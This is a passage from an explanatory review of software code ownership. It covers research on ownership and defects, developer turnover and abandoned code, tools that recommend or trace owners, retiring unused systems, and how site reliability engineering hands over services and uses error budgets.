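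Team size probably explains the reversal. Some projects had as few as two developers, so almost everyone passed the 5% threshold and the number of major contributors was effectively the size of the team. The total number of developers had almost the same correlation with bugs, 0.69. Some projects are also too small to provide much evidence, including one with six files and 12 commits.

Other researchers would struggle to recheck most of this literature. Of the 79 papers that Koana and colleagues reviewed, three shared both their data and their code, and about two thirds only described patterns in existing data. Most of the datasets show some correlation between code ownership and faults, so Suomi and colleagues seem slightly too pessimistic when they conclude that the correlation is still unclear. It is less clear whether ownership shares help predict faults once the size of the code, how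 often it changes and how many people work on it are taken into account.

### What else could produce the correlation

Suppose that every change to a program has a one in 50 chance of introducing a bug, whoever makes it. A file changed five times will have 0.1 bugs on average, and a file changed 100 times will have two. The busier file will probably also have more contributors and a lower top share. Only the busier file can have minor contributors under the 5% rule, because anyone who changes the other file makes at least 20% of its changes. A researcher would find that files with weak ownership have more bugs, even though who makes each change has no effect in this example.

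Size works in much the same way, because a long file has more places for bugs and gives more people a reason to edit it. Bad structure is harder to rule out. If one file handles several unrelated jobs, several teams will have to change it, and each can easily break something for the others. Engineers whom Greiler and colleagues interviewed gave this as one reason for weak ownership. Appointing an owner would not in itself fix the file's structure, although the owner might eventually split the file up.

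Greiler and colleagues replied to the objection about busy files with a second model that used only the number of times each file or directory had changed. Its precision was 0.19 and its recall between 0.03 and 0.27, far below the ownership model. They concluded that their results don't simply reflect activity. This is less convincing than it looks, partly because the second model's precision is exactly 0.19 for every product, for files and directories alike, which is an odd coincidence. Models of activity can also do far better than this. Nagappan and colleagues' churn model had found about 80% of the failure-prone binaries in Vista. A fairer test would add ownership to a model that already includes changes, size and complexity. When Foucault and colleagues compared the measures within a single model of that general kind, ownership added little.

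They had a better answer to the worry that causation runs the other way, with buggy code attracting helpers from other teams. They left bug-fixing changes out when they calculated ownership, and including those changes gave very similar results. Engineers who arrive to fix bugs therefore can't account for the whole pattern. But another team might reorganise a file because it keeps failing, and those changes would still count towards ownership.

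Statistical controls can also hide part of the effect of ownership. If weak ownership leads to careless work, and careless work needs many later changes, then the number of changes is partly a result of weak ownership, and holding it constant makes weak ownership look less harmful than it is. The same is true of the number of developers if outsiders contribute because no owner turns them away. The small contribution of ownership in the open-source models could therefore mean that ownership has no effect, or that it acts mostly through the variables the researchers controlled for.

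Researchers can make progress by stating the causes they assume before fitting a model. Sundelin, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues (2024) did this in *Governing the Commons* for ten teams that shared eight components of a large industrial system. They diagrammed what they believed influences how much duplicated code a team introduces, then fitted their model to 31,007 file changes. They couldn't measure two of the causes in the diagram, the team's knowledge of a component and its tendency to clean up after itself. The same team behaved differently in different components, as one would expect if familiarity or a sense of responsibility matters, but the data can't separate the two. Duplicated code is also only a risk factor for defects.

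*Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) uses related methods to estimate whether testing more of the code prevents bugs. It treats a developer's share of earlier commits as one of many confounders, along with whether the developer is new to the project and how complex the files are. Researchers could instead estimate the effect of ownership, but they would still need to measure everything that affects both ownership and bugs, and nobody has a good measure of how hard a piece of code is to get right.

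### Deliberate collective ownership

Some teams choose weak ownership. Under collective ownership, anyone on the team may change any part of the code, and the whole team is responsible for it. Commit shares look the same under collective ownership as under neglect, because in both cases many people make small changes.

Greiler and colleagues worked with the Office team for ten months and interviewed six of its members. Office discourages strong individual ownership. Its engineers work on many different files, but an expert in the area always hears about a change and approves it, for example through code review. The researchers showed engineers the weakly owned files, and many did not surprise them. Some files were passing from one team to another, and in others a second team was reorganising the code. The engineers mostly saw no need to change how they handled these files, except where bad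 structure forced several teams to edit the same one.

Greiler and colleagues were concerned to find several groups unexpectedly changing the same files at once. They suspect that these are cases of "non-ownership", in which developers change the same code with little communication and nobody answers for its quality. They recommend finding an owner for such files, who need not make all the changes but should know about them, perhaps by reviewing them. They also warn against imposing strong ownership everywhere, because it stops knowledge from spreading.

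The distinction is plausible, but the engineers' worries are not evidence about defects. Greiler and colleagues didn't report whether the unexpected files had more bugs than the deliberately shared ones. That comparison would be valuable because it would hold the number of contributors roughly constant while varying whether anyone was responsible.

Other evidence is mixed. Sundelin and colleagues describe a 2009 survey of 56 project teams at a US software company, in which collective ownership and shared coding standards both seemed to improve technical quality. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, who named better code quality as an advantage of shared ownership and more errors and failures as a disadvantage. Shared ownership could have either effect, depending on how well a team organises it. The Qt and OpenStack results fit this reading, since modules with many small contributions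 did better when the contributors also reviewed many of the module's changes.

### A randomised test of responsibility

An experiment avoids confounding. If researchers randomly choose which code gets an owner, large, busy and badly structured code should be equally common in both groups. Rigby and colleagues make this argument for randomised trials in software engineering and note that such trials are rare. Their trial at Meta is the closest thing to an experiment on ownership. When engineers had chosen only a team to review their code, assigning a named reviewer cut review time by 11.6%.

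The researchers wanted to counter the bystander effect, in which people are slower or less likely to act in a group than alone. One proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less responsible because others could act. In an earlier trial in the same paper, covering 82,000 code changes, the researchers gave engineers a better list of suggested reviewers. One of the top three suggestions took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59%, but reviews were no faster. Better suggestions alone therefore don't seem to speed up reviews, which makes it more likely that the later gain came from making one person responsible. The comparison is imperfect because engineers could ignore the list, whereas the later system assigned a reviewer automatically.

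The trial measured review time but didn't count the bugs that got through. A named reviewer might catch more bugs, or might approve the change sooner but as uncritically as the team would have.

A company with many neglected components could run a more direct test by giving a randomly chosen half of them a named owner now and the rest a year later, and comparing the two groups' failures during that year. Companies have to reassign software anyway, so this need not take much more work than doing it all at once. It would be better to count outages and other failures that users experience than to count bug reports, because new owners who look closely will report bugs that nobody had noticed. Bug counts might therefore rise in the first few months even if the software were getting more reliable.

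## How systems lose their owners and how owners are found again

A company that gives every system an owner this year will have to redo much of the work later, because systems keep losing their owners. They lose them in several ways, each of which removes something different and so affects how hard it is to find a replacement.

### Routes to orphanhood

The most familiar way for a system to lose its owner is for that person to leave. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard (2021) interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies and collected 41 situations in which a team lost knowledge because someone left or became unavailable. Robillard classifies these by whether the absence is permanent, whether the team expected it, and whether the person can still answer questions. A retiree who leaves a phone number is still partly available. Two weeks' notice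 can feel sudden if the person leaving is the only one who knows a new feature.

Robillard found that an internal move can amount to a complete departure, even though the person still works at the company. Some developers had forgotten software they had worked on for years. Others were so busy with their new project that they could take two or three weeks to answer an e-mail. One team lost knowledge without anybody moving, after a client cut the work from four full-time developers to eight hours a month and the developers forgot things they had never written down. The analyst who built the refund agent and now works in logistics could easily forget such things too.

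A reorganisation can orphan many systems at once. It may also remove the manager who would otherwise have noticed the gap and appointed somebody.

When a company cancels a project, the team usually moves on before the software is gone. Norman (2023), describing how Google deletes unused code, notes that cleanup takes time and the investment is not always easy to justify. Removing software can also be technically awkward. Meta launched a photo-sharing app called Moments in 2015 and shut it down in 2019. According to Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023), the app relied on shared parts of Facebook, so engineers couldn't simply turn off its servers and delete its tables.

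An incomplete handover leaves a named successor who can't do the job. Some handover sessions described in Robillard's interviews gave only a high-level overview. One developer's team recorded its sessions, but the recordings disappeared in the clean-up after a colleague left. A manager said people think they understood everything in a session until a customer reports a problem.

A system can also end up without an owner when a prototype becomes permanent, even if nobody leaves. Someone builds a tool to try out an idea, colleagues start to depend on it, and nobody agrees to maintain it or respond when it fails. The builder may still work with them and think of the tool as an old experiment. Studies of staff turnover can't detect these cases because they look for people who have stopped contributing.

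### Turnover and defects

Three studies examined whether code gets worse when people leave, and they reached three different answers.

Mockus (2010) studied a large project at the telecommunications company Avaya and found that recent departures were associated with a higher probability of customer-reported defects (reviewed in Aranda, 2011, *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*). Newcomers did not seem to increase defects, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. Measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, but the code's technical complexity mattered more.

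Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser, using directories instead of files. As expected, directories with more changes, more co-owners and less experienced developers had more defects after release. But once the researchers controlled for the number of co-owners, directories that more developers had left or joined had fewer defects.

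Different circumstances may explain the conflict. Avaya was laying off staff and experimenting with outsourcing at the time, while Chrome's team was growing fast. A layoff can remove the only person who understands a component, whereas a growing team is more likely to have someone who can take over. The conflict may also be partly statistical. Directories with many co-owners have more people to lose as well as more defects, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing owners from the effect of having many.

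Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, found nearly the reverse of Mockus's result. They compared two consecutive six-month periods in five open-source projects. Leavers contributed only in the earlier period, newcomers only in the later one, and stayers in both. For each module, they added up the lines of code each group changed and correlated each total with the density of bug fixes after release. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each correlation. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no relationship.

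| Project | Newcomers | Leavers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular.js | 0.12 to 0.69 | −0.56 to 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| Ansible | −0.21 to 0.68 | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.15 to 0.76 |
| Jenkins | 0.30 to 0.75 | −0.05 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| jQuery | −0.02 to 0.73 | −0.40 to 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.84 |
| Rails | 0.09 to 0.57 | −0.23 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.58 |

Foucault and colleagues conclude that newcomers' activity harms quality, while leavers' activity has no clear relationship with it. The table supports this only weakly. Stayers' activity is also associated with more bug fixes, in four projects compared with three for newcomers. Leavers' changes were also at least six months old at the release, while newcomers' were recent, so the newcomers' result may partly reflect where people had been working lately. The researchers tried to settle this with a model that included module size and the number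 of developers, but it gave no usable results.

Departures are also so common in open source that most may not matter. At least 80% of the developers in these projects were newcomers or leavers at any given time. In Angular.js, most of the leavers' work came from one major contributor who was inactive for the six months before version 1.0.0. The modules where leavers had been most active did not need noticeably more fixes.

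Moves between modules of the same project had almost no relationship with bug fixes either. This needn't contradict Robillard's interviews. A developer who switches modules in an open-source project still sees the same discussions, and others can publicly ask them about the old code, but a transfer inside a large company can put someone under a different manager, with no time set aside for questions.

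### Abandoned files and the truck factor

Counting the people who leave a project doesn't show whether anyone who stayed knew the code. Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tried to measure this at Avaya and on Chrome by looking for abandoned files. They counted a file as abandoned once people who had left owned at least 90% of its lines, and defined a project's knowledge loss for a quarter as the number of files that became abandoned in that quarter.

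Knowledge loss varies greatly from quarter to quarter. Nassif and Robillard (2017), in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, applied the method to eight open-source projects, including Chromium, the project behind Chrome. Chromium lost an average of 268 files per quarter, but an average of 700 in the worst 5% of quarters. Apereo CAS, a login service, lost no files in the median quarter, but an average of 103 in the worst quarters, about 11 times the mean. A team that plans for average turnover would be badly unprepared for such a quarter.

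Both studies also simulated the same number of developers leaving at random. The simulated losses were mostly larger than the actual ones, which suggests that people who have written a lot of the code are less likely to leave. In seven of Nassif and Robillard's eight projects, at least a quarter of the files abandoned when developers left stayed abandoned for two years or more, and in five projects more than half did.

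An abandoned file isn't necessarily an orphan. The method counts only the last person to change a line as understanding it, so it leaves out reviewers and anyone else who has read the code. It also can't distinguish a neglected file from one that works well and needs no changes. It does show a company where to check whether someone could make a repair.

The developers who take over abandoned files are mostly experienced. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Wilson, 2021) reports that 81% of them at Avaya had at least a year's experience, compared with 54% on Chrome. Newcomers in their first quarter took over only 16% of the Chrome files. A new hire is therefore unlikely to replace a lost owner quickly, and the extra work tends to fall on people who already maintain other code.

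A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble. To estimate it, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, identify each file's main author from who created it and who made most of the changes. They then find the smallest group who are the main authors of at least half the files. Suppose a project has 100 files, and Ana is the main author of 40 and Ben of 15. The truck factor is 2, because Ana and Ben together cover 55 files and no single person covers 50.

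In a sample of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, 57% had a truck factor of 1 and another 25% had a truck factor of 2. Even OpenSSL, a cryptography library that two thirds of web servers used, depended on a single developer until 2014, when the serious Heartbleed bug became public.

Avelino and colleagues then looked for projects that had lost all of these main developers, meaning that each had stopped committing at least a year before the project's latest commit. They found 315 such projects (16%) and counted 128 of them (41%) as survivors because at least one new main developer had taken over. One new main developer was enough in 86% of the survivors. Of the rescues, 64% came in the first year after the loss and 23% in the second.

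The projects that nobody rescued still received a median of 126 more commits, all from people who never became main developers. A manager who looked only for recent activity would think such a project was healthy.

A company's internal software might do better or worse than 41%. Companies can order someone to take over and pay them to do it. But these open-source projects were among the most popular in their programming languages, and anyone in the world could volunteer. Of the new main developers who explained why they had stepped in, 53% said they were using the software themselves. The users of an internal tool are often a few people in another department who can't program.

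### Recommending owners from logs

A large company can't wait for volunteers, and it has far too many assets to ask about each one by hand. Facebook's answer was Ownesty, the system that recommends better owners. Ahlgren and colleagues explain how it works:

1. Ownesty takes the company's existing list of assets and owners as a starting point, along with any owner named inside the asset itself.
2. It searches logs for contact between people and assets. The log of a database tool, for example, shows who took which administrative action and when. Software turns these records into numerical features, which differ by type of asset.
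3. It learns from past decisions. When someone accepts or rejects a recommended owner, that decision becomes a labelled example.
4. A model ranks the plausible candidates, usually between 3 and 100 people or teams. The researchers prefer simple models such as shallow decision trees, because the people who receive a recommendation need to understand the reason for it.
5. Someone accepts or rejects the recommendation. This updates the list and produces another labelled example.

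Facebook automated this because of the scale. It had a few hundred types of asset, many millions of files and millions of database tables. For one type of scheduled data job, with about 100,000 assets, the company recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months. Facebook was working to improve its ownership records at the time, so the figure doesn't show how quickly such records normally decay, but it does suggest that many of the old entries were wrong or out of date.

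Ahlgren and colleagues don't report how often Ownesty's recommendations were right. A high acceptance rate would not show that they were, because people may accept a recommendation because it looks plausible, and the model then learns to make more like it. The features also favour people who touched a file recently. One explanation the researchers suggest for a recommendation is that a person would have ranked as the owner if they had touched the file in the last two days. An engineer who fixed a single fault yesterday might qualify without knowing much about the file.

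Choosing a successor is hard even with good records. Rigby, Zhu and colleagues recommended a successor for each departing developer based on who else had worked on related files. Their recommendation matched the developer who later took over 34% to 48% of the time, though that developer may not have been the best choice.

### Tracing cloud resources to people

AI agents can now search more kinds of records than Ownesty's models did, including free text. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that starts from a cloud resource, such as a database or a certificate, and looks for the people connected to it. They wanted to find someone to fix the weaknesses that security scanners detect. The organisation they studied didn't use its standard owner tags at all.

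Like Facebook's researchers, they treat the owner as a set of people or teams. They grade each person's connection to the resource by one of five patterns and give each a weight for scoring:

| Pattern | Connection to the resource | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit owner | The person's name is on it, or a record shows that they created it | 1 |
| Direct work | Builds, changes, runs or answers for it | 1 |
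| Indirect work | Does the same for something around it, such as the account it runs in | 0.5 |
| Relies on it | Uses it or reports problems with it | 0.25 |
| Peripheral | Has some weaker link, such as a mention | 0.1 |

The weights depend on who else is involved. For example, direct work counts for 0.75 if the resource has an explicit owner, and indirect work counts for 1 if nobody works on the resource directly. Software accounts never count as owners. When an automated process created the resource, the agents look for the person who wrote the code or the work ticket behind it.

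Before tracing the owner of any resource, the system profiles the organisation. Agents propose rules for finding ownership in its records, such as "this tag names a code repository, and the people who write that code also work on the resource". Ordinary software tests each rule on the organisation's data and keeps it only if it leads to people and works on examples other than those it was based on. The agents also write a guide to which tags are reliable and which leads don't help find an owner.

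An agent then investigates each resource. For example, it can infer from the name payments-api-prod-alb that a resource belongs to the live version of the payments service, then search tickets and code for that service. Fixed rules require the agent to base each conclusion on records it has retrieved, separate facts from inferences, retry or explain every failed search, and either link or rule out each person it mentions. The software, not the agent, calculates the confidence level from scores for the evidence.

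Gilat and colleagues tested the system on 100 resources from Amazon's cloud and compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on the same resources. Claude Code had access to the organisation's live systems but no prior knowledge of the organisation and no definition of ownership. They pooled both sets of names, checked them against the records and calculated weighted recall, the share of the pool's total weight that each had found. Someone who works on a resource directly has a weight of 1, and someone who works on it indirectly has a weight of 0.5. If two people work on a database directly and one works on it indirectly, the total weight is 2.5. An agent that finds one of the direct workers and the indirect one scores 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%.

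Across all the resources, the specialised system reached 92.1% and the unprimed agent 54.8%. Both found nearly all of the 49 explicit owners, the specialised system 47 and the unprimed agent 48. The difference came from people who worked on a resource without being named on it. The specialised system found 131 of these 141 people, and the unprimed agent found 53. Code history supported nearly half of the specialised system's verified names, but the unprimed agent hardly used it. Not counting the one-off profiling, the specialised system cost $0.63 per resource and the unprimed agent $0.68.

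The comparison probably exaggerates the gap for some purposes, because an agent that hasn't been told that an owner is a set of people may reasonably stop after finding one good name and then score badly on recall. A fairer test would give the unprimed agent the same definition.

The test also covered only one organisation, with 73 people in its directory, so the profiling may work less well elsewhere. The pool contains only people whom at least one of the two systems found, so true recall may be lower than 92.1%. Language models judged the evidence and assigned the patterns. Their judgements matched the researchers' on 9 calibration cases and 23 borderline ones, but the researchers made no wider comparison with human judges. All four researchers work for Sola Security, a security company, and the system depends on a data store from their earlier work.

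The study also provides little information about true orphans. The specialised system found at least one verified person for 99 of the 100 resources, but "verified" means only that records connect the person to the resource, not that the person would agree to own it. People who have left the organisation are excluded, so if the only expert has resigned, the system has to suggest someone with a weaker connection.

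For the refund agent, it would probably name the analyst, who created the agent and is still in the company directory. That would be correct by the study's definition, but the alert would still go to someone in logistics who is already ignoring it.

### From a name to an owner

Someone identified as a possible owner becomes the owner only if they accept the job, learn how the system works and have time to look after it.

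Acceptance is partly negotiated. Ahlgren and colleagues note that people may reject a recommendation, delegate it or take it to a manager, and that these decisions don't depend on facts alone. An engineer may have good reasons to refuse a fragile, badly documented system, even if the logs show that nobody knows it better. If a company makes refusal difficult, it will get people who own systems in name only.

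Understanding a system takes longer than most handovers allow. Robillard's interviewees described having to guess why a predecessor had written code a certain way. When customers complained about a feature, some couldn't tell whether it was faulty or working as intended, because only the original designer had known what it should do. After an incomplete handover, one developer needed at least three or four days, sometimes working more than eight hours a day, to locate a problem. Recorded sessions were often a poor substitute because people had to watch an hour of video to find one answer.

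Some handovers worked better. One executive asked a departing developer to pick out the code changes that best showed how to do a certain kind of task, and the two went through them step by step. The changes later served as a model for similar work. Practice also seems to matter. A manager at another company had taken notes on a program but had never run it alone, and later struggled to follow the notes. A sensible handover would therefore have the new owner make a change and deal with a fault while the old owner is still available to help. For the refund agent, this could mean changing the $200 limit in a test version and then switching the agent off.

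Avelino and colleagues asked new main developers what obstacles they had faced. Lack of time was the most common, mentioned by 7 of the 27 who answered the question. Another 5 had trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the previous maintainers were absent. The survey went only to people who had succeeded in becoming main developers, so it missed anyone who gave up for lack of time or access, and the obstacles are probably more serious than these figures indicate.

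A manager who assigns a system to a new owner should also say what that person can stop doing. Otherwise the time for it will have to come from something else they look after, which may then be orphaned.

### Retiring the system instead

If nobody suitable will accept a system, the company can retire it after confirming that it is no longer needed. This is often the better choice, because it leaves more time for the remaining systems.

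Meta automates the deletion of unused code and data. Its software looks for code that refers to a type of data and counts how often live services read that data. If it finds no references and no reads, it sends the responsible team a ticket and waits for a set time. It then blocks all access to the data for a further period to check whether anyone still needs it, and deletes the data afterward. If someone does need the data during that period, the company can restore access. The software doesn't wait for anyone to acknowledge the ticket, so a team that has dissolved or stopped reading its messages can't hold up the process. According to Meta, the system removed 12.8 million types of data in a year.

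Meta handles code more cautiously. Engineers usually review each deletion, although the software can delete code in some programming languages without review. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports more than 100 million lines deleted over five years, while *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), a conference paper on the same system, reports 104 million for the last year alone, so the normal rate of deletion is hard to determine. Meta also admits that some wrong deletions have reached its live services, typically because one piece of code called another in a way that the analysis had missed.

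Google has a similar tool, which Norman says has deleted nearly 5% of all the company's C++ code. It treats a program as unused if nobody has run it for a long time. Automated tests don't count as use, because otherwise unused code with tests would never be deleted. Some engineers dislike being asked to delete code they wrote, so the team puts a lot of effort into explaining each request.

These tools remove systems that nobody uses, but an orphaned system is still in use. The refund agent handles customers' messages every day and would pass any test of activity. So would an automated nightly report that nobody reads. Even at Meta, a forgotten debugging script that mentions a type of data is enough to keep that data from being deleted.

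Temporary blocks are still useful for orphaned systems, because the people who complain are the ones who depend on the system. They may also make good owners, since many open-source rescuers were already users. But a block is only safe if someone would notice it quickly. A system that runs once a year could stay blocked for months without a complaint. If the retailer blocked its fraud model and the refund agent treated a missing score as low risk, customers would not complain, and the losses would appear much later.

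Announcing the end of a system also helps the people who depend on it. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Navigating Dependency Abandonment* (2024) summarises research on widely used packages in npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code. Abandonment was common, and many projects that relied on an abandoned package did nothing about it. Projects removed such packages significantly faster when the maintainers had explicitly announced their end of life. An owner who is leaving and can't find a successor can at least make this announcement, which takes far less time than a handover.

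## How site reliability engineering assigns responsibility for running services

Most of the handovers described so far happened because somebody was leaving. In site reliability engineering (SRE), software engineers run services against agreed reliability targets, and handovers are planned and happen while the people who built the service are still around. Google started the practice and has documented it in detail. After a handover, the developers decide what the service should do and write most of the code, while a reliability team receives the alerts, called pages, and keeps the service running.

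### From a request to a handover

The process starts when developers ask for support, but many don't get it. Google generally has fewer than one reliability engineer for every ten developers, according to its *SRE Engagement Model*, so the reliability team supports only services important enough to justify the effort. Other developers get written guidance, or a consultation in which one or two engineers spend a few hours studying the design.

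A service that the team picks goes through a production readiness review, which checks whether it is fit for another team to run. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* sets out the steps:

1. One to three reliability engineers agree with the developers on a reliability target, a timetable and a training plan.
2. They study the service against a checklist written for it. For example, does an update reach too much of the system at once? Does every failure that users can see set off a suitable alert? They also read the reports on recent incidents.
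3. They rank the problems and negotiate a plan with the developers, and both teams work on the fixes. The length of this step varies most.
4. They train the rest of the reliability team, with the developers' help, using talks on the design and practical exercises.
5. The reliability team takes over gradually, including access rights and control over changes. The developers stay available to advise.

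*Making the most of an SRE service takeover* (Hilton, 2017) also describes two ways for a reliability team to practice before taking over a service. For a week, the team shares the developers' alerts and grades each one by whether users are suffering and whether the person on call could do anything about it. Later, a reliability engineer shadows the developer on call. Both receive each alert and work on it together, but the developer remains responsible.

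Developers normally keep their own on-call rotation after the takeover, because the reliability team won't understand some failures. This also helps prevent orphaning, because two groups now know the service and one can leave without taking all the knowledge with it. But Google found that each takeover needed two or three reliability engineers for two or three quarters. The retailer's refund agent would probably never be given priority for a takeover, and small tools like it are among the most likely to lose their owners.

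### Error budgets

The reliability target is a service level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows:

$$\text{error budget} = 1 - \text{SLO}$$

For a 99.9% target, the budget is 0.1%. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service can fail completely for 43.2 minutes and still meet its target. Partial failures use the budget more slowly. If traffic is steady and a tenth of requests fail for an hour, that uses six minutes of it.

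| SLO | Budget over 30 days | Budget over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 21.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 129.6 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 13 minutes |

Whether a service stays within its error budget also depends on the period measured. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Life comes at you fast* describes an incident of about an hour and a half that left the coding agent Claude Code with "one nine" of availability (less than 99%) over 60 days, though it still had two nines over 90 days. With a 99% target, the service would have exceeded its budget over 60 days but not over 90.

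Suppose a payments service has the 43.2-minute budget. A faulty release takes it down for 25 minutes on the 4th of the month, and another takes it down for 12 minutes on the 11th. That leaves 6.2 minutes, so a third release like either of these would break the target. The developers therefore postpone their next feature and investigate why bad releases cause such long outages. If they find that restoring the previous version takes 25 minutes and cut this to five, the monthly budget will cover eight bad releases instead of one, so they can release more often.

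Google's teams agree on a quarterly error budget that determines how fast they release. When plenty is left, Google recommends spending it on faster feature work instead of making the service more reliable than necessary. When the budget runs out, both teams prioritize repairs. In more serious cases, they declare a feature freeze, and most engineers on both teams work on the problem.

Somebody has to enforce an error budget by stopping releases, perhaps on the day the sales department has promised a feature to a large customer. According to Google's *SRE Team Lifecycles*, following an error budget policy requires the agreement of the company's leadership. Without that agreement, a product manager can release despite the reliability team's objections, and can overrule a nominal owner in the same way.

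Error budgets also do little for an orphaned system. They work by moving engineers from feature development to repairs, and an orphaned system has no engineers assigned to it. It may have exceeded its error budget for six months with nobody responsible for checking.

### Handing a service back

A reliability team can return a service to its developers. Hilton gives the example of a service that used to produce a steady 20 to 30 pages a week and now produces 100. It still meets its SLO, but the pages leave the team no time to improve anything. The team offers the developers four options: change the service less often, make its alerts less sensitive, give up the team's support for two of their other services, or take this one back. The developers choose, because they know best which services matter to them.

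Google also allows a reliability team to hand a service back to its developers if the team can't meet the SLO within an agreed amount of toil, meaning repetitive manual work. This gives developers a reason to care about reliability, because otherwise they could release careless code and leave the reliability team to deal with the consequences.

Returning a service to its developers is safer than most ways of losing an owner because somebody is waiting to receive the alerts, but it depends on the development team still existing. In the "abandoned" stage of Google's service lifecycle, the developers typically resume support and the reliability team helps with incidents as best it can. If the service has internal users, the reliability team hands its management to whichever users remain. Those users have a strong interest in keeping the service running, but they may be unable to repair it.

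Google describes one case where dividing responsibility worked badly. Two reliability teams supported a data analysis pipeline that was critical to revenue, and had worked with its developers for about ten years. When the pipeline began to reach its limits, the developers started building a replacement and gradually moved their effort to it. Even modest changes to the old pipeline became difficult, while its use kept growing fast. The reliability teams knew how to run the old pipeline and were paying attention to it, but they couldn't decide how much time the developers spent on it.

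Google eventually disbanded both reliability teams and gave the developers control of the old and new systems, which it expected to overlap for 18 to 24 months. It reports that troubleshooting improved because the people on call now understood the software's internals, although they had to learn operations quickly. It gives no outage figures from before or after the change.

### Teams that run what they build, and shared platforms

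Many companies have no separate reliability team, and developers respond to alerts for the services they build. The person who gets the alert can then usually fix the cause as well as the symptom, and has a good reason to. Nobody needs to hand over the service until the team changes.

A team that runs the service it wrote has nobody to hand it back to. If the service misses its SLO, Google advises the team to stop feature work until reliability improves. If the team still can't cope, it should lower the SLO unless management provides more people or equipment. Lowering the target is honest, but it may mean that users get a worse service because the team is too small. A reorganisation is also more dangerous for such a team, because it can remove the authors and the people on call at the same time.

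Shared platforms are a third arrangement. A central team provides the tools for releasing, monitoring and running software, and each development team remains responsible for what it builds with them. Google moved towards this when its developers began splitting large programs into many small services. Each service needed some operational work, and Google's reliability engineers couldn't review every one. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a Google research programme that surveys software teams, reports that 90% of organisations have adopted platform engineering, but this figure doesn't show how much operational work their platforms take over.

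Google's tools for fighting abuse are an example of this change. Their developers needed to release new defences quickly during attacks, but the reliability team kept asking for more analysis of possible side effects. Over several years, the developers set up an infrastructure team called Ares, which learned production work from the reliability engineers and rebuilt the tools on a common base. After that, most new features didn't need the reliability team's approval. The reliability team limited its work to the underlying infrastructure, and Google says that reliability didn't suffer.

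A good platform can also make orphaned systems harder to notice. If the platform automatically restarts failed programs and replaces broken machines, a program can run for years after its last developer leaves. The retailer's IT department could keep the refund agent available this way without knowing whether $200 is still the right limit.

### The evidence that SRE works

Most of the evidence comes from people who practise SRE, many of them at Google. Their accounts help explain how the arrangement works and how it goes wrong, but they can't show how reliable the same services would have been under another arrangement.

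The broadest comparative data come from surveys. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022* (2022) asked teams about SRE practices in neutral language, so respondents didn't need to know the term. Using the practices didn't predict better reliability until adoption passed a certain level, after which the relationship was strong. Stanke (2023), in *Reliability and SRE in the 2022 State of DevOps Report*, goes further and says that a team practising SRE only lightly is likely to become less reliable.

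Both accounts explain the pattern as teams suffering early setbacks and then improving. This may be right, but the survey compares teams at different levels of adoption rather than the same teams over time. Teams that adopt many practices may simply have better managers or more money. The survey also measures reliability by how well teams meet their own targets, so a team with easy targets can score highly. DORA is also part of Google, which invented SRE and has an interest in SRE's reputation.

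In the survey, teams with stable membership ran more reliable services, which is the result most closely related to ownership. Stable teams probably know their systems better, but unreliability could also cause people to leave, because they are repeatedly woken by alerts. Stanke reports that burnout is 1.6 times less likely in teams that run very reliable services, which fits either explanation.

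Comparing Google's SRE-supported services with its other services wouldn't show whether SRE support makes services more reliable. SRE teams take on a service only after it has passed a review and its developers have fixed the worst problems, and they can return services that cause too much trouble. The services they keep would look reliable even if the teams did nothing after taking them over. On the other hand, SRE teams choose important services, which may be larger and harder to run.

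Google could use the waiting list to run a better test. If several services had passed the review and the reliability teams could take only half of them this year, Google could choose by lottery and compare outages in the two groups. It already runs experiments on incident response. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports a randomised A/B test in which giving on-call engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%. That experiment tested a tool rather than who should own a service, but it suggests that Google could test ownership too.

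### Outages in a machine learning pipeline

A machine learning pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, trains a model on it and puts the model to use. If such pipelines mostly fail in the same ways as other software, an ordinary reliability team should be able to run them.

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages of one of Google's largest and oldest pipelines. They classified each outage by whether it concerned machine learning and whether it arose because the pipeline was distributed across many machines. Most of the outages had causes not directly related to machine learning (60 of 96, according to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of Stanford course notes). Typical faults included a scheduler that ran jobs wrongly and a program that joined data from different sources incorrectly.

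*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by a Google engineer, gives somewhat different shares for the same study, describing 30% of the outages as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". The difference may come from borderline cases, since an outage can involve a model but be of a kind that also affects other systems. On either count, faults specific to machine learning were a minority.

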